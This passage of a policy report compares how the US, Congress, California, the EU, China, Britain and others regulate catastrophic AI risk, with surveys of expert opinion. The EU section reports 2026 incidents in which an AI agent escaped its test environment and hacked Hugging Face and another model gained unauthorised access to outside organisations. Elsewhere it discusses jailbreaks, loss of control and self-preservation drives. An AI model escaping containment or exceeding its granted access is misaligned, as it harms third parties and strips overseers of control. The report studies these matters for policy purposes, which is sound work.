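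*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first decisions. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk under three headings: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". No one at the meeting discussed any new law or regulation that could punish either.

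Federal policy now covers subjects close to those in Biden's 2023 order, including weapons, cyberattacks and control, and again involves reports to the government. But Biden's reporting rule was based on a statute, while the task force asks for reports under an agreement that companies can leave.

Seven weeks later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for their promises, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording about the boards is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have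 an independent committee meet by the same date.

Dates make a promise easier to check, and anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that hires one on December 31 will have kept its promise. Much will depend on who the auditors are and whether they publish anything.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills with the word "catastrophic" in their official descriptions appeared on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require independent audits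 and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter requirements for larger companies, and set uniform national standards to prevent what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Obernolte and Lieu had led the House's AI task force together in 2024, so these ideas came from the House's own specialists, one from each party. Support then spread to people with more power over the legislative calendar. In the autumn, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A reported Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still far from agreement.

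By early December there were three bills that would have gone further than anything Biden had ordered. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
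| Stage | Revised text outlined on 19 November | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft | Announced on 3 December |
| Who tests models | Independent verification bodies | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification bodies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet federal standards | The government must approve each advanced model |
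| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Trump disclaimed in June, but Hashim and colleagues remark that it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Their remark is only one sentence in a newsletter, but it fits the Anthropic suspension and suggests that companies already treat federal approval as necessary.

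The last row shows the biggest reversal. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors offered federal duties in return for uniform national rules that would override state laws. Trahan's November version sets a federal minimum and lets states add to it. Dropping the override lost the bill its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, though he and Trahan are still talking.

The SAFE AI Act is unusual in covering the development of models as well as their release. It would let CAISI require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs that produce them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research and so stop recursive self-improvement. Trahan's revised bill lists the same danger as a category of catastrophic risk. Jacobs stressed civil penalties and emergency powers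 in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and said that safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong regulation, ranks the SAFE AI Act first because it thinks the bill would do most. It acknowledges as a weakness that most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would apply from the middle of 2028. Some researchers expect automated AI research to begin well before then.

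The other three proposals would let companies build more powerful models under certain conditions, but the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid the goal itself. Few others were calling for such a ban when the two announced the bill at the start of September, with the Senate in recess and the House occupied with other matters. By 20 November, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) published *Policy can still work on short timelines*, a growing number of members were calling for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement.

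None of these proposals can pass quickly. A bill that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which will help the proposals get hearings and committee votes. Trump can still veto what they pass, and he has said AI companies should police themselves.

### California returns to the ideas it vetoed

Hashim and colleagues argued in November that the states offered the best chance of fast action because Washington might stay blocked. On 18 November Newsom's office released a report he had commissioned, which proposed letting California "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns if a catastrophe were imminent. It also proposed independent monitors inside the laboratories. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a little over two years earlier, had included both shutdown and outside checking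 provisions.

The experts' proposal was not binding, and Newsom's term as governor was about to end. His successor, Xavier Becerra, said the next day that he would work with the legislature from January to carry it out. Before then, on 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and compulsory plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

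If the package passes, California will go from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to limiting what they may build. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws remains the obvious threat to the package, since the attorney general's task force could sue. A state limit on research would also give the companies a stronger legal argument than SB 53's paperwork requirements did, because they could move the work to another state and then argue in court that California should not govern it.

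## How far has the framing entered the policy of other countries, and which parts of it?

Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, its officials have been able to fine a company that neglects the risk of people losing control of its model. Most other governments have gone no further than setting up an institute, issuing a guideline or making a promise. The table shows the highest of the five levels of adoption each has reached on catastrophic risk.

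| Government | Key document | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) | Binding duty |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Binding duty, though the act names no catastrophic danger |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Voluntary commitment |
| Britain | Promise of a frontier AI law (2024) | Voluntary commitment |
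| Japan | G7 code of conduct for advanced AI (2023) | Voluntary commitment |
| Canada | Voluntary code on generative AI (2023) | Institution |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Mention |
| 13 African countries and the African Union | National and continental AI strategies | Mention at most |

### The European Union

The idea of catastrophic AI risk entered EU law through the preamble to the AI Act. The key passage, *Recital 110*, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, problems of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. Much of the wording, which was in the preamble by June 2024, came from voluntary texts adopted in autumn 2023. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is from the Bletchley Declaration, and the lines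 on weapons and self-copying models closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted that October under Japan's presidency.

The Act's binding part requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure that California and South Korea use. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter thought this threshold would soon cover too many companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

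Companies had a year from August 2025 to comply before they faced penalties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers even after that year to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, those powers began on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force from 10 August, sets rules on how companies must open a model to inspectors and how a case can end in a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is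 higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

That summer's incidents made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

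The investigation has exposed a weak point in the law. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers think the Act's research exemption may put testing outside its scope. The code's signatories accept that they should manage risk during development as well as after release, but the code is voluntary and the exemption is law. If the lawyers are right, the EU's most detailed rules on loss of control do not apply to testing, and the first two clear cases both happened during tests.

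The EU AI Office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the office's model evaluation unit as enforcement began, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The leaders of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

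Still, the part of the Act that deals with catastrophic risk kept to its timetable. It belongs to the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added to a 2021 European Commission proposal centred on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, as the Commission confirmed when enforcement began. The rules for general-purpose models came into force, with fines, sixteen months earlier.

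### Scoring the EU's code

Deciding which level a document has reached takes several judgements. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is a useful example because its content is detailed and its legal status is awkward.

1. **Mention: yes.** The chapter lists four dangers that signatories must consider for each model that carries systemic risk: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. An official could not quietly drop the subject, as a minister can after a speech.
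2. **Definition: yes, with a gap.** Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include self-improvement and models that create or improve other models on their own, so recursive self-improvement falls within the definition. But the chapter sets no number of deaths and no sum of money. A systemic risk must arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, which narrows things somewhat. Two careful assessors could still disagree about whether a model that wrecked one company's servers would qualify.
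3. **Institution: no.** The AI Office receives the companies' safety frameworks and reports, but it got its mandate and staff elsewhere. Giving the chapter credit for the office would count the office twice, once here and once under the Act.
4. **Voluntary commitment: yes.** Signatories promise to write a safety framework and, before they release a model, to identify its risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if not. They must also estimate when they expect to build a model more dangerous than any they have now. That is an unusual thing to ask of a company, because the answer tells a regulator how much time it has.
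5. **Binding duty: no.** A company may refuse to sign. It must then satisfy the Act in some other way.

The chapter reaches level four on its own and level five together with the Act. Level five is the right score for the EU as a whole because the two texts concern the same dangers. A coder has to check for this overlap in every case, since a country can have a detailed text about catastrophe and a strict law about something else.

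### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee and the computer emergency response centre, covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. The 2025 update added "prevent loss of control" to its principles. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a study led from Tsinghua University, classes the framework as non-binding guidance.

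China's strictest AI rules, by contrast, are about content. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative model that could influence opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard of April 2025 set detailed tests for 31 kinds of risk, from unsafe content to unfair commercial practice. Neither requires companies to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Adding the framework to the Interim Measures would put China at level five for a danger that its binding rules do not cover.

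Emergency planning is the more unusual part of Chinese policy. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan put "artificial intelligence security" incidents on a list for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten types and four grades of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after each one. The Tsinghua study interprets the plan as a sign that officials take catastrophic risk seriously. That is plausible given what else is on the list, but "artificial intelligence security" is broad enough to cover a large data leak, and many of the incidents in the guidelines are ordinary security failures.

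In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with "alignment checks". An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and added five signatories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have written a framework that goes further, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" past which a developer may have to stop. It is a model for companies to copy, and the state has not adopted it. The Tsinghua study recommends that regulators make such policies compulsory, which suggests they are still far from doing so.

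### Britain's promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The government's first King's Speech, in July 2024, committed it only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024), a technology news site, noted at the time that this stopped short of promising a bill. No bill has appeared since, and *King's Speech 2026* (2026), from the legal publisher SCL, found none in the programme for 2026.

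AI regulation came back onto the UK government's agenda after the summer, although ministers did not agree on what to do. In September a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later the Chinese outlet Jiemian News relayed reports of a plan to make frontier companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring (*英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测*, 2026). The government then added a clause to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion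 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

In November a Commons committee with a Labour majority set out what the law lacked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including:

- no statutory power to obtain access to a model;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to stop a dangerous model;
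- no controls on how a company uses a model internally before release.

The last of these is the same gap that lawyers see in the EU's Act.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that development was concentrated in the United States and China and that Britain could lose access to new models if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The interview came at the end of a week in which the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had both warned about AI.

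The EU put duties on the same American companies, and most of the developers concerned signed its code. This weakens Reynolds's argument but doesn't refute it, because a bloc of about 450 million people can impose terms that a country of about 70 million may not be able to. His refusal doesn't necessarily rule out the cybersecurity clause, which would let ministers inspect a company when they choose, whereas a testing law would oblige every frontier developer to submit its models. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have a binding power over developers more than two years after Labour promised binding rules for them.

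### South Korea, Japan, Canada and India

Unlike Britain, South Korea has a law regulating the largest AI models. Under the AI Basic Act, developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and keep a system for dealing with safety incidents. The act does not specify what those risks are. It adopts the catastrophic framing's idea that the largest models need their own rules, but not the reason for it, which is that such models could cause a catastrophe. The largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

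As G7 president in 2023, Japan led the work on the code of conduct that later supplied the wording of the EU's recital. In its own 2024 guidelines for business, it asks developers of the most advanced systems to follow that code. But under Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials can only investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, so Japanese law does not oblige anyone to address the dangers that Japan helped to put into European law.

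Canada's general AI bill, introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The voluntary code that the government published as a stopgap in September 2023 asks companies to assess foreseeable misuse and protect their systems from attack, but it has no provision on weapons or on models that escape control. The framing has reached Canada's institutions through its AI Safety Institute and its long support for the researchers who raised the alarm, including Yoshua Bengio.

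India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 favour innovation over restraint and state that no new AI law is needed for now. Their list of risks nevertheless includes loss of control, meaning AI systems that disrupt public order and safety, but they attach no specific duty to it. A search for the phrase would group India with the EU, although their requirements have almost nothing in common.

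### Africa's national strategies

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, the July 2026 study of African policy mentioned earlier, is the most systematic comparison of a whole region. It covers the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the Union between 2023 and 2026. The researchers, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, read every document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied to sort by topic with software.

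They scored each strategy on four things:

- its tone, which could be enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", meaning that it treats AI as a development tool that needs managing;
- how strongly it presents AI as a source of economic development;
- how much attention it gives to safety;
- how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

All 14 strategies scored "high" on development, but their safety scores varied widely. Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety; Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union scored medium to high; and South Africa scored medium. The other six, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia, scored low.

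The speeches showed a similar overall pattern, though some countries' speeches differed from their strategies. The study sorted the speakers into "development champions" (Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda), "governance advocates" (South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union) and "strategic balancers" in between (Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda). Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Officials can include a chapter on safety in a strategy even if the country's leader chooses to emphasize other subjects in speeches.

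The near-term harms in these documents are mainly disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, weak cybersecurity and job losses. Kenya's strategy adds the power of large platforms and foreign control of data, and Nigeria's sorts risks into formal categories. The study calls such harms "proximate" and contrasts them with "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power, the weakening of human oversight and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. It found hardly any sustained discussion of structural harms.

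The study reports no check on whether a second reader would have given the same scores, and it gives the number of countries with strategies as twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the method section. More important for catastrophic risk, a country can score high on safety by addressing only near-term harms, so Nigeria's and Morocco's scores are not evidence that either has taken up the framing. The finding also probably overstates how much attention African governments give to safety, because the study covers the most active countries and most African states have no AI strategy.

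### Which dangers the documents name

The table compares twelve official documents, with a few American ones for reference. "Yes" means that the text names the danger itself, and "partly" means that it names a closely related one.

| Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: voluntary code (September 2023) | No | Partly: attacks on the AI system | No | No |
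| G7: code of conduct (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Partly: models that copy themselves | Partly: models that train other models |
| United States: Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU: AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: models that train other models |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act (January 2025) | No | No | No | No |
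| China: National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | No | No | No | No |
| Britain: launch of the AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU: Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: SB 53 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States: Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Yes | No | No |

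Cyberattack appears in nine of the twelve documents, weapons in seven, loss of control in six and recursive self-improvement in one. The documents are well known and not a random sample, so the difference of one between weapons and loss of control is not meaningful. Cyberattack's lead is firmer, because every document that clearly names any of the four dangers names cyberattack.

Loss of control entered government policy at least as early as misuse, but misuse, especially cyberattack, has so far lasted better in official texts. Britain's 2021 strategy included a concern about "non-aligned" general AI two years before the Bletchley summit, and the Bletchley Declaration, Executive Order 14110 and a recital in the EU's AI Act each named both risks. Governments later shortened their lists. Britain kept weapons and cyberattacks in 2025 but left out loss of control, and the Federal Register text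 of Trump's June 2026 order leaves out weapons as well.

One reason is that police forces, spy agencies and export controls already deal with hacking and weapons-making, but none of them is set up to deal with a model that resists its own developer. The African study similarly argues that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit familiar regulation. The incidents of 2026 have started to change priorities, at least in Brussels, where the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement. The Commission's enforcement announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), had already mentioned public concern about AI acting outside human control.

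### What the larger counts can and cannot show

A dozen documents chosen by hand can mislead. The largest collection on the risk side, the MIT AI Risk Repository, holds more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks, but it catalogues dangers that people have described, so its totals reveal little about which ones governments acted on. It is most useful as a common vocabulary. The African study used it to define its categories and matched its "structural" category to the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain. However, the repository files weapons under malicious actors and AI that pursues its own goals under system safety, so anyone counting catastrophic risks in African strategies would have to code the strategies again using those two domains.

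AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, is more useful for this question because it tags each document by the risks it covers. However, the tags for some of the most important texts are unfinished. Those for the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) are awaiting a check by a second editor, and those for Executive Order 14409 were still in progress. The collection also leans heavily towards American documents, so a total by type of risk would mostly describe the United States.

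*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, measures how well countries have prepared rather than what they say. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and badly on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and the share was equally low for controls on how models are deployed. Many governments have therefore created a body to think about the danger but have no dependable way to learn that something has gone wrong. The report treats "catastrophic and existential risks" as one of five groups of risk and judges them the least understood, while it finds that misuse, false information and failures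 of critical systems are already doing real harm. It does not rank countries, and it excludes military uses.

That exclusion illustrates the first gap in such counts, which is unpublished policy. The US government's framework for testing models remained unpublished weeks after officials had finished it, and the Tsinghua study mentions reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. Defence ministries may worry about loss of control in documents that coders will never see. A count of public texts is likely to be most incomplete for the governments with the most to hide, which include those with the strongest AI industries.

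Translation also complicates comparisons between countries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same official phrase can seem to be about accidents in one English version and attackers in another. A comparison of how Beijing and London use "safety" would therefore partly reflect translators' word choices.

Counting mentions of a danger also gives each mention the same weight, whatever document it appears in. The table has a "yes" for loss of control in both the EU's code and India's guidelines. Under the EU's code, a company's handling of that danger can help decide whether it is breaking the law, while the mention in India's guidelines has no consequences. South Korea has a "no" for all four dangers, although its law binds the developers of the largest models. According to the African study, strategies tend to promise more than their governments can soon carry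 out, and the same caution applies to richer governments. The EU's 36 model evaluators have a text to work with that names all four dangers, but no company has yet paid a fine under it.

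## Does the gap between researchers' evidence and officials' standards explain the delay?

One explanation for the delay is that officials are seldom able or willing to act on the kinds of evidence and reasoning that persuade researchers. This report calls that gap "epistemic distance", which does not seem to be an established term in writing on AI policy. The nearest earlier idea is in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on cooperation between people who study AI's present effects and people who study its long-term ones. The paper attributes part of their disagreement to different ideas of "acceptable uncertainty" and of which data and arguments count. It is mainly about how scholars disagree with one another, so applying the idea to officials extends it.

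### Evidence, vocabulary and access

Officials find recorded harm the easiest evidence to defend. In 2025 the Trump administration told the American testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and researchers who feared a loss of control had little evidence of that kind. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as solid for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for dangers that may come with later models it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One theoretical argument, from Bostrom, is that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, which researchers call "instrumental convergence". Officials can follow this reasoning, but they have no record of how often systems have behaved this way.

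Researchers also use terms that outsiders rarely know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which Bostrom's institute had recommended to the White House as a research topic in 2016. If many people who build AI don't know these terms, most ministers' advisers probably don't either.

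Vocabulary is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. The American research plan of 2016 and Britain's 2021 strategy already used some of the researchers' terms, and by September 2026 voters were using them too. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes constituents in suburban New Jersey asking their member of Congress about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world.

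Access to evidence is a harder problem, because companies hold much of the best evidence about dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have reasons to keep such information to themselves. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a company preserves its bargaining power with regulators by being vague about what would make it act.

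Some of the secrecy has a better justification. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses information too dangerous to share widely, and warns that fear of spreading it could hold back work on safety. A full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would convince a minister, but it would also show a terrorist how to make one. The AI safety institutes let officials see some of this evidence in private, but mostly with the companies' permission.

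### How far the experts disagree

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, had more than 2,500 respondents who had published in leading AI outlets. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, and that the mean was above 10 per cent. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above one in ten. Individual estimates differ far more, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy saying 99 per cent and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, less than 1 per cent.

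Field's own survey is much smaller, but it covers the reasons behind the numbers. The group columns below show average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
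| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The shares agreeing with the first and third statements add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that people overstate it, and an official could honestly quote either figure.

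Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who think of AI as a tool that its owners control and those who think of it as an agent with drives of its own. People in the first cluster knew less of the safety literature. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It is just as possible that scepticism causes the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

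Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. If a short explanation doesn't persuade machine-learning experts, a better briefing paper may not persuade a ministry either.

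Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied to the survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so. The column for safety researchers represents at most about ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

### Why disagreement favours waiting

Governments usually plan by agreeing on a forecast and then choosing a policy to suit it. Mengesha argues that this method ends in gridlock when the parties cannot agree on the forecast. Mengesha also cites experiments, designed with climate change in mind, in which players must together contribute enough to avert a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. Governments and companies are in a similar position to these players,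 because nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before it could cause a catastrophe.

A demand for better evidence can also be a way to delay regulation. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recalls that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s, which protected both industries. The comparison is limited because smoking was already killing people in numbers doctors could count. It shows that some people who ask for proof are stalling, but it doesn't help identify them.

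Hadfield-Menell argues that limited evidence is a reason for governments to act, starting with rules that produce more evidence by making the risks easier to find, study and debate. The paper lists 15 goals for such rules and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more towards them.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

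Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the best-known argument against basing policy on the catastrophic framing in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan was also one of the reviewers of Britain's 2023 discussion paper. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society about as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they don't mean it will be mundane or predictable (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

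Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case by defining a risk as speculative if the true danger may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent estimate of nuclear war is different, because no further observation is likely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor classify a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a speculative risk.

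They doubt this danger because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put such a machine in charge of anything important, because it would already have failed at a minor task. They regard a model that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, and note that testers can examine a model's inner workings and use AI to help with the testing.

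Their argument about policy is harder to answer. Keeping powerful models in a few hands makes sense if the danger is a superintelligence, but it makes things worse if the danger is people abusing AI, because it concentrates power. A compromise could fail against both dangers. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

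They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes early-warning systems, failure reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Many people who fear extinction from AI want the same things.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of this view and rejected the half about safety. Thompson argued that AI develops dangerous abilities which even its makers do not foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say a restriction needs a stronger justification if it:

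- responds to a harm that people expect but have not yet seen;
- falls on companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products;
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed building in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The reply works well for misuse but is weaker for loss of control, because a developer whose own model escapes can't attribute the harm to someone else's use of it.

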